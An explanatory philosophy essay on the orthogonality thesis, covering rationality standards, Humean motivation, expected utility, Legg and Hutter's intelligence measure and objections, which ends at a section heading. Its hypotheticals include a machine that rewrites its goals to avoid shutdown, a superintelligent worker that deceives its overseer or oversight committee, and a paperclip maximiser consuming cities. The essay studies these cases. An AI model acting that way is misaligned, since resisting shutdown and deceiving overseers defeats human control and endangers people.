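# Intelligence, rationality and whether reason constrains goals

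## What intelligence, rationality and goals mean in this debate

Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether perfect reasoning would rid a person of certain goals, or at least show that those goals were mistaken. Those who answer yes think reason can judge ends as well as means, so wanting strangers to suffer would be a sign of faulty thinking. Those who answer no think reasoning only helps people get what they want, and is as useful to a poisoner as to a nurse. The dispute has recently become practical as well, because people who expect machines to reason better than humans want to know whether the machines' goals would also improve.

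Discussion of machines usually starts from the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) pictured intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph (hence "orthogonal"), on which every point stands for a possible agent. His thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom means that the combinations are logically possible, and he adds that giving a machine a chosen goal might be far from easy in practice. He also allows for exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not remain intelligent for long. Because of such exceptions, his Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, called the thesis false if taken literally. He defended a narrower version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more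 or less any final goal, provided that the goal is simple enough for the agent to work with and does not refer to the agent's intelligence.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it serves a further goal. Suppose a student works evenings to pay for a botany course, which she takes simply because she wants to understand plants. Understanding plants is her final goal. Working and paying the fees are instrumental, and she would quit the job if she got a grant. The thesis concerns only final goals. Nobody in this debate denies that intelligence changes instrumental goals, since a more intelligent agent finds better ways to achieve its final goals and abandons worse ones.

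Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning in general. He avoids "rationality" because some philosophers use that word for a "normatively thicker" concept. His example is a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who does not mind any pain that will occur on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought the man irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and argues only that the man need not be unintelligent. Armstrong thinks even "intelligence" has too many connotations and would prefer "efficiency", but he keeps the established word.

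Here, a concept is "thicker" if it sets more standards for what an agent should want or do. This differs from Bernard Williams's usage in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), where "thick ethical concepts" such as cruelty, courage and gratitude both describe conduct and evaluate it. Calling a man cruel conveys something fairly definite about how he behaves, while calling him bad conveys very little beyond disapproval. Williams was sorting ethical concepts by how much they describe. A concept of rationality that describes hardly anything, such as "doing whatever one has most reason to do", can still be thick in the sense used here because it demands a lot of an agent.

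### Three standards, from thin to thick

Instrumental rationality, the most minimal of the standards, is choosing effective means to the ends one already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives an everyday example of failing to do this. Someone intends to shop for groceries today and believes she must get on her bike now to do so, but does not intend to get on her bike. An observer can see that something is wrong without judging whether the groceries are worth having.

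Structural rationality is coherence among an agent's own beliefs, preferences and intentions. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal will think he should give up the first belief and an anarcho-capitalist the second, but both can agree with someone who has no politics that the two beliefs are incoherent. Coherence is formal in the sense that we can see Ravi's beliefs conflict while knowing almost nothing about his circumstances, his evidence or who is right about tax.

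Substantive rationality requires more than coherence. It consists in responding correctly to normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of an action or attitude. A man who stakes his life savings on a horse race may be perfectly coherent if he wants the thrill, knows the odds and has no wish that conflicts with the bet. People who call him irrational mean that the reasons against betting are overwhelming and that he has failed to respond to them.

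The ordering needs one qualification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also puts the grocery case under structural rationality, as a clash between an intention, a belief and a missing intention. That is reasonable if the only question is whether people intend what they take to be the necessary means. But intelligence in Bostrom's sense is a skill that includes getting the facts right. A shopper who sets off for a shop that closed last year has intentions that fit her beliefs, but she won't get her groceries there, so a person can be coherent and still bad at achieving things. The restriction on final goals does increase steadily from the thinnest standard to the thickest. The instrumental standard places no restriction on them. The structural standard forbids certain combinations, but allows any single goal as long as the agent's other attitudes fit with it (Kant hoped to get much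 more out of consistency). Only the substantive standard can count a goal as mistaken in itself.

A case in *Which Reasons?* (Fogal and Worsnip, 2021) shows that someone pursuing a goal can meet one of the last two standards and fail the other. Talia intends to count the blades of grass in her garden. She gets no great pleasure from it, it serves no other purpose, and it takes time that she could use better. She also knows that she must keep track of the running total, but she cannot be bothered to and so does not intend to. Pursuing a project that is not worth pursuing is a substantive failure, and not intending the means to it is a structural one. If she started keeping a careful tally, she would correct the structural failure, but the project would still be just as pointless.

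Greater coherence can even take someone further from the truth. Fogal and Worsnip describe two brothers, Tom and Tim, who each believe that they are Superman and that Superman can fly. Tom has tried to fly and failed, and believes that he cannot. Tim believes that he can. Tim's beliefs are more coherent than Tom's, but he holds one more belief that goes against all the evidence. If the same holds for goals, making an agent's preferences more coherent does not guarantee that they will be better.

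Some philosophers, including John Broome, deny that substantive rationality is a kind of rationality. In one of Broome's examples, Lois has a piece of fish in front of her that contains salmonella, but she has no way of knowing this. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, yet Lois is plainly not irrational if she eats it. These philosophers conclude that rationality depends only on what is in a person's mind, while reasons depend on facts outside it. Defenders reply that rationality requires people to respond only to the reasons that their evidence makes available. Fogal and Worsnip give the example of someone who believes that a glass of petrol is gin and tonic. Drinking it is rational if a barman served it and it looks and smells like gin, but not if it stands in a car mechanic's garage and smells of petrol, however sincere the belief. The reply seems a good one, and the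 dispute is partly about a label, since philosophers who reserve "rational" for coherence still accept that there are reasons against gambling away one's savings. But the label matters for the question about goals, because two philosophers can agree on every fact about Talia and still disagree about whether a fully rational agent could want what she wants.

Social scientists drew versions of the contrast well before anyone applied it to machines. In *Economy and Society* (1922), Max Weber separated instrumentally rational action, in which people choose means by calculating how to reach an end, from value-rational action, which people perform because they believe it is worthwhile in itself, whatever its prospects of success. His distinction only partly resembles the modern scale, because he was classifying people's motives. He would count a fanatic's devotion to a worthless cause as value-rational,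 but it would fail the substantive standard.

The political theorist Jon Elster (2016) distinguishes a thin theory of rationality from a broad one in *Rationality*, the opening chapter of *Sour Grapes*, first published in 1983. The thin theory requires only consistency within a person's beliefs, within her desires, and between both and her actions. The broad theory also requires the beliefs and desires themselves to be rational in a more substantive sense. This is fairly easy to spell out for beliefs, which must be grounded in the available evidence. Elster finds desires harder, and proposes that autonomy is for desires what judgment is for beliefs. The fox in the fable, who decides that he never wanted the grapes he cannot reach, has consistent desires, but they are not really his own.

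Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, likens Elster's procedure to Weber's. Both begin with the formal model and bring in richer standards only where it fails. Mongin doubts that this is as economical as it seems, because it tries to avoid a full theory of which beliefs and desires are rational while taking up questions that belong to that theory. He thinks Elster does best where he drops this caution and addresses the broad theory in its own terms. The difficulty is general, since consistency is comparatively easy to define, but adding to it in small steps does not obviously lead to a judgment about what is worth wanting.

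### Expected utility

Economists and decision theorists have a precise model of the thinner standards. An agent assigns each possible outcome *o* a number *u(o)*, its utility, which records how strongly the agent favours that outcome. It also assigns a probability to each outcome given each act *a* that it could perform. The expected utility of an act is then

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*),

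where the sum runs over all the outcomes. One multiplies the utility of every outcome by its probability under the act, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total.

Suppose Anna and Boris each control the same dam on the night of a storm. They have read the same forecast and both accept that the chance of a flood in the valley below is 5% with the gates open and 40% with them shut. Anna wants the valley to stay dry, so she assigns a value of 100 to a dry valley and 0 to a flood. Boris reverses those values because he wants the village there gone so that he can buy the land cheaply.

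| | Gates open | Gates shut |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flood | 5% | 40% |
| Anna's expected utility | 0.95 × 100 = 95 | 0.60 × 100 = 60 |
| Boris's expected utility | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.40 × 100 = 40 |

Anna opens the gates and Boris keeps them shut. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake or misjudged a probability, and neither could correct the other by pointing to a fact about the weather. More knowledge does not make them agree either. If a better forecast puts the chance of a flood with the gates shut at 70%, Anna's figure for keeping them shut falls to 30 and Boris's rises to 70. Each now prefers his or her own choice by 65 points, up from 35.

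Utility in this sense is neither pleasure nor self-interest, though people often equate being rational with looking after oneself. Parfit challenged that view with a case that Chappell reproduces in *Parfit's Ethics*. A man who knows all the relevant facts and is thinking clearly chooses a painful death because it will save several other people. His choice is worse for him, but it is hard to find anything irrational in it. An expected-utility model can represent his choice by assigning high utility to the others' survival.

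The model does constrain how preferences fit together. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if someone's preferences meet a few conditions of coherence, they choose as if maximising expected utility for some assignment of numbers to outcomes. One condition rules out circles, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. Boris meets the conditions just as Anna does. Expected utility captures the instrumental and structural standards but not the substantive one.

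Armstrong observes that the orthogonality thesis would be trivially true of an artificial agent built on this plan, with its utility function written into the program, because engineers could replace that function with any other and leave the planning and calculation unchanged. He does not rest his case on such agents. Neural networks, evolved programs and human beings have no clear and separate utility function to replace. The example of the dam shows that correct calculation does not determine what to aim at, but it leaves open whether every capable mind keeps its calculations separate from its aims. Some critics of the thesis suspect that minds like ours do not.

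### Two claims about reason and desire

Writers usually trace the view that reason does not constrain goals to *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a short section of David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). The section contains two claims, one about psychology and one about criticism. Later writers often conflate them, but each needs its own defence.

Hume's psychological claim is that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Mathematics has no influence by itself. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts with someone only because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt. People learn what leads to what by reasoning about causes and effects, but this knowledge doesn't move them if they care about neither the cause nor the effect. The impulse to act has to come from a passion, and reason can only direct that impulse. Reason cannot hold a passion back either, because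 only a contrary impulse can resist an impulse. The modern version of this claim is the Humean theory of motivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) states it as the view that desires are necessary for motivation and beliefs are not sufficient for it.

Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, offers a different argument for much the same conclusion. If a belief doesn't match the world, that is a reason to give up the belief, whereas a mismatch between a goal and the world is a reason to change the world. To have a motive is to have a goal, and Smith holds that a belief is the wrong kind of state to embody one.

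The claim about criticism is that no basic preference is contrary to reason. Hume argues that a passion, unlike a belief, does not represent how things are, so it cannot be true or false. Since only something that can be false can conflict with reason, a passion cannot. People call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when they choose means that will not achieve the end. In both cases, he says, the fault lies in the judgment rather than the passion. His notorious example is that it is "not contrary to reason" for him to let the whole world perish rather than suffer a scratch on his finger.

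Taken strictly, this view is too narrow to account even for means-end rationality. Smith imagines a man who wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting before him is a Picasso, but has no desire to buy that painting. The man is irrational even if all his beliefs are true and well founded. Explaining why requires a norm about which desires to form, given the desires and beliefs one already has. Smith thinks Hume's followers can accept this limited, instrumental norm without giving up anything they care about, because it governs only what people should want given that they want something else.

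Smith describes a theorist, the "desire-rationalist", who accepts the psychological claim but rejects the claim about criticism. The desire-rationalist agrees with Hume that beliefs need desires in order to motivate anyone, so a belief about how to help someone never produces a desire to help unless some desire is already in the background. But the desire-rationalist also holds that every fully rational being has this background desire, which is to promote the satisfaction of each person's desires, and that whoever lacks it falls short of what reason requires.

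The opposite combination is just as consistent. In a well-known example of Thomas Nagel's, a man realises that his heel is on someone's gouty toe and at once wants to move it. He may have had a standing desire not to hurt people, or the realisation alone may have been enough to produce the new desire. A philosopher who thought it was enough would reject the Humean theory of motivation, but she could still accept the finger-scratching passage in full and hold that a man who felt no such desire would be making no mistake and would only be differently made. Smith's other theorist, the "belief-rationalist", stops just short of that position. He holds that reason requires no particular desire outright, but that certain beliefs produce certain desires in anyone whose reason is in order, so a man who had the beliefs and stayed unmoved would be at fault.

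Even if the claims are independent, people often hold them together, partly because of an argument that Schroeder, in *The Humean Theory of Reasons*, calls the Classical Argument. Nothing can be a reason for someone to act unless it could motivate that person, and nothing motivates without a desire, so there is no reason without a desire. This argument draws a conclusion about reasons from a premise about psychology. Schroeder accepts the conclusion but thinks this is a poor way to reach it. He starts instead from the example of a party where there will be dancing, which is a reason for Ronnie to go, because he likes dancing, and a reason for Bradley to stay away, because he cannot stand it. If all reasons have a common explanation, cases like this are the best place to look for it, and this approach does not depend on how motivation works. Schroeder adds that there is an excellent case for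 thinking that Hume himself did not hold the Humean theory of reasons.

Christine Korsgaard has argued that the claims are less independent than this. She holds that doubts about whether reason can motivate always rest on doubts about whether rational principles govern ends. If such principles exist, a rational person would act on them, much as a rational person believes the conclusion of a sound argument, and neither case would need a special mechanism. Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, objects that this only defines what a rational person is. Someone could grant that the principles exist and still ask how grasping one, without help from any desire, makes a person act. Russell seems right that this question remains, and if it does, the psychological claim needs its own answer.

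The two claims are not equally important to the orthogonality thesis. One possible objection to the thesis is that enough intelligence would bring certain beliefs, for example about what is good, and that those beliefs would bring certain motives. The Humean theory of motivation rules out the last step, so Bostrom cites it in support, though he thinks the thesis could survive without it. He does not need the claim about criticism. Even if Boris's wish to see the village under water breaks every standard that reason sets, the gates stay shut, and he has worked out the chance of a flood as well as anyone could.

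## The paperclip maximiser and the thin definition of intelligence

The standard example in discussions of machines is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary artificial agent whose only final goal, which nobody shares, is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) credits it to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* lists it alongside a machine that counts the grains of sand on Boracay and another that calculates digits of pi for ever. The paperclip maximiser gets no pleasure from paperclips and has no use for them. It works out which of its possible actions would lead to the most paperclips, and takes that action. It might therefore study metallurgy, deal honestly with its suppliers for as long as that kept it supplied with wire and, if it became powerful enough, use cities and the people in them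 as raw material.

Few people would call the machine rational in the substantive sense, since it is hard to see what reason anyone could have to value paperclips above everything else. By the instrumental standard it may be faultless. Bostrom calls it intelligent and leaves open whether it is also rational, because he wants the concept that is most useful for predicting what a system will do. Suppose a factory owner hears only that her new machine is irrational. It might be muddled and harmless, or highly competent with an aim she would hate, and she would need very different precautions in each case. If she hears instead that it is extremely good at planning and that its goal is to make paperclips, she can predict that it will secure a supply of steel and find a way round a broken conveyor belt. Her predictions improve as the machine becomes more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent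 is more likely to recognise what serves its goal. She could predict some steps, such as staying in operation, without knowing the goal, because they help with almost any final goal.

Bostrom worries that people who ask only whether a machine's conduct is justifiable may overlook systems that fail every such standard and are still very powerful, though he does not dismiss the question. Yudkowsky argues more bluntly in *Orthogonality Thesis* that if an agent can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture the energy of a star, defining "intelligent" to exclude it does not make it any less able to build them.

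Armstrong's preferred word, "efficiency", shows how much vocabulary influences people. He observes that it sounds plausible to say that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous to say that all "superefficient algorithms" designed by humans would accomplish the same task. He also repeats an online commentator's question about how good a computer would have to be at chess before it started feeding the hungry. This is a useful check on intuition, but it does not refute anybody, because a chess program has no information about hunger, whereas a machine with general intelligence could read everything people have written about it.

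### Legg and Hutter's formula

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the thin concept mathematically precise. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected ten definitions of human intelligence, most by psychologists, and looked for what they had in common. The typical definition describes someone who must cope with surroundings she does not fully know, and can do so more or less successfully. Success implies a goal, but the definitions do not specify it. Their summary is that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

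To formalise this, they picture an agent and an environment taking turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1 indicating how good the agent's situation is. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins in each round, and the agent guesses how many will land heads and earns a reward when it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

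Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.

*V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. (A string of a trillion zeros is long but not complex, because a very short program can print it.) The factor 2^(−*K*(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each additional bit of complexity, so simpler environments count more.

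Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/1,024. A generalist with an expected reward of 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one scores about 0.113. A specialist with an expected reward of 0.1 in the simple environment and a perfect 1 in the complex one scores about 0.013. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which could only play chess. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with past observations, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody could run AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* in general.

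The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their idea of tying intelligence to performance in decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The disagreement shows that even a thin concept of intelligence contains some norms, since it needs a standard for good inference, but it has no standard for goals. An environment could reward an agent for curing a disease or for spreading one, and Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence would treat the two alike.

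The formula also leaves out how an agent works inside. Legg and Hutter accept that an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would count as highly intelligent if it performed well enough. They likewise treat understanding and consciousness as relevant only if they measurably affect performance.

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the goal comes from the environment's reward signal, and the formula measures how much reward an agent actually collects. A paperclip maximiser would have no motive to win rewards for playing chess unless winning led to more paperclips, so it could get a low score despite being able to win easily. Legg and Hutter say that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and its environment. Intelligence would then belong to the part that plans, and one could ask what happens when somebody connects that part to a different goal.

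*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) measures the computational capacity that makes achieving goals possible, without needing to specify a goal. This definition is even thinner, but it is less useful for Bostrom's purpose because we cannot predict what a machine will do from its capacity alone.

### Whether the thesis is true by definition

If "intelligence" means skill at achieving whatever goal an agent has, the thesis that intelligence can go with any goal may seem trivial. The philosopher John Danaher raised a suspicion of this kind soon after Bostrom's paper appeared. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), he accuses Bostrom of playing a "dubious definitional game" in setting aside Parfit's thicker concept of rationality. Armstrong grants that some philosophers will find the thesis too obvious to need defending, and he wrote in an online version of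 his paper that it "seems trivially true" of ideal agents such as AIXI.

The suspicion is partly right, because under this definition a pointless or cruel goal does not in itself make an agent less intelligent. But the definition leaves open whether a high degree of this skill can exist together with every goal. Someone might define a fast horse as one that runs a mile quickly, whatever its colour. There could still be no fast white horses, if the gene for a white coat also weakened the heart. In the same way, a final goal of making paperclips might require some defect that impaired a mind's reasoning about everything else.

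In a thought experiment by Yudkowsky, aliens credibly offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special difficulty working out how many paperclips a plan would produce, or searching for plans that produce more. They would still eat and do scientific research, because starving or ignorant people make fewer paperclips.

Yudkowsky's weak form of the thesis is that some possible agent has making paperclips as a final goal, because this is a manageable problem. The strong form is that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or defective, and could make paperclips at least as well as an equally capable mind that aliens were paying to do it. He excludes goals that nobody could achieve for any payment, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

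The strong form could be false. A mind that made paperclips for their own sake might have to avoid noticing how pointless this was, and that blind spot would make it a worse scientist than one that made them for money. Yudkowsky says that such a discovery would count against the thesis, and that he does not want the thesis to be true merely because of how someone has defined the problem. The strong form is therefore not true by definition. The weak form isn't either, because a definition of intelligence cannot guarantee that any particular agent is possible.

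Leaving the definition aside, people often conflate three claims about a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser: that one is possible, that someone could build one, and that someone is likely to.

### Whether such an agent is possible

Bostrom defends the possibility claim mainly by answering the objection that an intelligent agent would form moral beliefs and be motivated by them. He offers three ways the orthogonality thesis could hold even if the Humean theory of motivation is false.

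An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override anything its beliefs moved it to do. A paperclip maximiser's moral beliefs might give it some motivation to spare a village, but its desire for paperclips would give it a stronger motivation to take the steel from the village's bridges. Danaher is sceptical because he thinks that a moral belief provides a decisive reason and so would motivate very strongly. But a strong reason doesn't always produce a strong motive. Someone may judge that he has decisive reason to stop drinking, yet be only slightly moved by that judgement and keep drinking.

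Alternatively, an agent might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Danaher replies that intelligence includes having accurate beliefs, since nobody can reason well about means and ends without learning about the world. He is right about beliefs that help with prediction. A machine that did not know that steel rusts would lose a lot of paperclips. Moral beliefs are less clearly useful in this way. To deal with people, the machine must know what they consider cruel and how they react to cruelty, but it could know this without having any view about whether cruelty is wrong. Danaher's reply works only if an agent with accurate beliefs about everything else would also have true moral beliefs, and he assumes this without arguing for it.

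Bostrom also suggests that a mind might be so alien that it had nothing like beliefs or desires, in which case a theory about which beliefs motivate would not apply to it. He says the orthogonality thesis would hold if someone could build such a mind to pursue any given final goal. Danaher objects that this condition just restates the thesis, and he seems to be right. Such a mind would avoid one objection to the thesis, but imagining it gives no evidence that it could combine high intelligence with any given goal. Danaher makes a similar complaint about Bostrom's whole defence, which answers counterarguments but offers no formal argument for the thesis.

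Armstrong's argument starts from AIXI, which would work with any reward signal and so could pursue any goal whose achievement can be measured. Since AIXI cannot exist in practice, he imagines an AIXI-like being with some goal *G* that has to design an agent that can exist in our world and serves *G* as well as possible. If the designer succeeds, its product is the intelligent real-world agent that the thesis requires, even though the designer itself is impossible.

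A great deal depends on that "if". An unlimited designer can find the best real-world agent with goal *G*, but the best one might still be rather stupid if goals like *G* somehow interfere with thinking. Armstrong goes on to put the argument as a challenge. He says that anyone who denies the thesis must believe that for some goal *G*:

- no efficient algorithm with that goal can exist in the real world;
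- a being with that goal and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one;
- a highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years and huge resources;
- a rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve *G* itself;
- no alien society could achieve it either;
- no pattern of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, would produce a highly efficient agent with that goal;
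- no evolutionary or environmental pressure would produce one.

The list is less damaging than it looks. Armstrong says that the later claims all derive from the first and serve to show how strong it is, so someone with a good reason for accepting the first need not be troubled by most of the others. The exception is the claim about a human society, which Armstrong thinks runs counter to everything known about human nature. People have organised themselves to build pyramids and to exterminate their neighbours, so it is hard to believe that they could not make paperclips if a powerful being threatened them. But a critic can accept that they could and still deny the thesis, because people under threat would make paperclips in order to survive, and paperclips would be only an instrumental goal.

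Another of Armstrong's arguments helps to close this gap. A person with a gun to his head will work hard on the details of a task he does not care about, and the gun does not make him any less intelligent. Armstrong proposes combining the gunman and the worker in a single program. The gunman is a component, which can be quite simple, that counts the paperclips and penalises or erases the worker if there are too few. The worker is any capable system that values its own survival above all else. Armstrong counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, and by that test the combined program has the goal of making paperclips.

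Someone could fairly object to the word "final", since no part of this program values paperclips for their own sake, but the program would still endanger people near the factory. A more practical weakness is that a very intelligent worker might deceive the gunman. Armstrong admits a similar weakness in a related scheme, in which a committee of overseers with human-level intelligence controls a superintelligent machine. That scheme fails if the machine can trick any such committee.

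### Exceptions

Bostrom gives other exceptions besides the mind that wants to be stupid. He notes that complex motivations need memory, so a very simple mind might be unable to have them. A goal must also be connected to how the agent makes decisions, or it would not be the agent's goal, and that connection may also require some intelligence.

Armstrong's exceptions are more exotic. A machine might want to prove a statement that mathematicians could construct to be unprovable by the more intelligent machine it would become. It might want to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. Some goals might take five planets' worth of material to write down, or take the agent twenty years to look up each time.

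*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) argues that these concessions go further than Bostrom allows. It points out that Bostrom called the constraints "weak" in 2012 and dropped the word from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It argues that the constraints defeat the thesis, read strictly, because they rule out indefinitely many goals for indefinitely many minds. This is true of a thesis about every goal without exception, but Bostrom wrote "more or less any". The exceptions don't rule out a paperclip maximiser, because paperclips are easy to describe and have nothing to do with how intelligent their maker is.

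A more interesting exception is a paperclip maximiser that gives up its own goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe a machine that reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe from shutdown. It therefore rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, and makes the new code easy for them to read. This serves its original goal, because it will make more paperclips if it keeps running. Later, pressure from rival machines reduces paperclips to a small part of what it pursues.

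Miller and colleagues use "strong" and "weak" differently from Yudkowsky. Their strong thesis is that, in any given environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. Their weak thesis is that for more or less any such pair, there is some environment in which the two are compatible. They present the story as a counterexample to the strong thesis only, and accept that a machine far more powerful than everything around it could keep its original goal.

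The case qualifies the claim that goals and intelligence "freely vary", because the goals the machine ends up with depend on how well it can foresee other agents' reactions. But it doesn't support the idea that intelligence reveals which goals are worth having. The machine adopts kindness because kindness leads to more paperclips, and it would have adopted cruelty if its neighbours had rewarded that instead. Armstrong avoids the problem by making a claim only about which agents can exist, not about how their goals might change over time.

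### Whether anyone could build one

Something may be possible in principle even if no engineer could build it. Armstrong acknowledges that his arguments do not prove the thesis for machines people could build, though he thinks they make it more likely.

Armstrong begins with the variety of human goals. People have been saints, serial killers, conceptual artists and what he calls instinctive accountants, and the goals of great scientists have been almost as varied. If engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can probably build one with any goal that some human has had, for instance by copying a particular brain. They might then alter the copy. Armstrong imagines starting with a charity worker obsessed with saving lives in countries the worker never visits, and replacing "saving lives" in the worker's motivation with "maximising the number of paperclips". He rightly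 calls this more speculative, since nobody knows whether the altered copy would pursue paperclips with the same energy and good sense.

For machines above the human level, Armstrong relies on the idea of an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions about the world. Suppose someone connects an oracle to an ordinary machine whose goal is to make paperclips. The machine queries the oracle about the outcome of each action it could take, then takes the action predicted to produce the most paperclips. The pair behaves as a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. A critic who denies that anyone could build such a pair has to claim that the oracle would stop predicting accurately, or stop cooperating, when the questions came from a machine with the wrong goal.

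This is a good argument against the view that intelligence itself brings good goals. It is weaker against the possibility that people will only ever learn to build superintelligent systems by some method that also instils certain goals. Armstrong distinguishes convergence, the claim that all superintelligent machines designed by humans would end up with one of a few goals, from incompleteness, the claim that some large categories of goals would be out of reach. He finds convergence very unlikely, partly because designers who saw it coming would do everything they could to prevent it. He concedes that his argument works less well against incompleteness, but incompleteness alone would make the thesis false for machines that people could build.

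The goals an AI can pursue also depend on its design. Yudkowsky notes that AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limited computing power, can only have goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and that it would be hard to give it the goal of creating massive diamonds in the outside world. He does not count this against the thesis, which requires only that some possible design can pursue the goal. But an engineer with only one workable design is restricted to the goals that design can pursue.

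### Whether one is likely

None of this makes a paperclip maximiser probable. Yudkowsky describes an argument from the size of the space of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and therefore that many chances for at least one to have any given property. He admits that the argument is very generic. It concerns whether a certain kind of mind exists somewhere in the space, and engineers do not choose minds from that space at random.

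Bostrom does claim that a machine with a simple goal like paperclips would be easier to create than one with human-like values, but that is a separate judgement about engineering, and it could be wrong without affecting the thesis. Tarsney gives the thesis a suitably modest reading, on which an AI system's being very good at means-end reasoning does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that imagining a clever paperclip maximiser is beside the point, because what matters is whether a mind far more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann would realise, as it developed, that some things are not worth doing. That is a reasonable question about what to expect, and the mere possibility of a paperclip maximiser does not answer it.

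A more far-reaching objection is that intelligence and values develop together and cannot be separated afterwards. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a version of this objection in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), arguing that Bostrom's example assumes a "pure" intelligence for which there is no support in psychology or neuroscience. The brain structures that control thinking are richly connected to those that control perception and movement, and people seem to build many of their abstract concepts on bodily experience. She concluded that human intelligence appears to be a closely integrated system that includes emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and that it is not at all clear that these can be separated.

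Her evidence concerns how one species thinks, so it cannot show that every intelligent system must think the same way. It also supports the claim that intelligence is integrated with a body, emotions and a sense of self more than the claim that it brings good values, since Armstrong's serial killers have all three. The paperclip maximiser need not lack common sense either. It may fully understand that people would object to what it is doing, unlike a machine that takes a careless instruction too literally.

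The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen revived the objection in August 2026, this time considering language models. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) says that these models are remarkably intelligent, although in his opinion they have no feelings, no vulnerable body and no drive to preserve themselves. If he is right, language models already have intelligence without several of the attributes that Mitchell doubted could be separated from it. Heylighen thinks that values are different. In living things, perception and reasoning evolved to pick out what mattered for survival, so values act as filters that determine what is relevant. An agent without such filters would face the frame problem, the impossibility of examining everything that might bear on a decision. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves a turn and about 60 turns, there are some 4 × 10^88 possible sequences.

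Heylighen argues that language models avoid the problem by predicting plausible continuations of human writing, and that they absorb human values along with human knowledge. If asked to design a system for maximising paperclip production, such a model might suggest ingenious new materials, but it would never propose feeding people into the factory. He therefore says that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

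This is mostly an argument about likelihood, and it deserves weight as one. If developers make intelligent machines by training them on what people have written, the machines will probably resemble people more than Bostrom's machine. But their values come from the choice of text and training, and different choices could produce different values. Heylighen himself says that language models take their goals from their users, and that developers must train them to refuse when a user wants to make a bomb. The refusals would be unnecessary if the models' knowledge were useful only for good ends.

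Heylighen also claims that the frame problem makes any realistic utility function physically uncomputable, and that a model forced to maximise paperclips would become less creative and less intelligent, even at making paperclips. This contradicts the strong form of Yudkowsky's thesis. Heylighen is surely right that no machine could compare every possible future and pick the one with the most paperclips, so a literal paperclip maximiser cannot exist. But a machine designed to cure malaria couldn't compare every possible future either, and nor could people making paperclips for the aliens' money. They would all need rules of thumb about what to consider. Chess computers use such rules, and they beat every human player while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible games. A paperclip maximiser would need much broader rules than a chess computer, including many about how people behave,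 but the rules would only have to identify what was relevant to making paperclips.

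## The man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays

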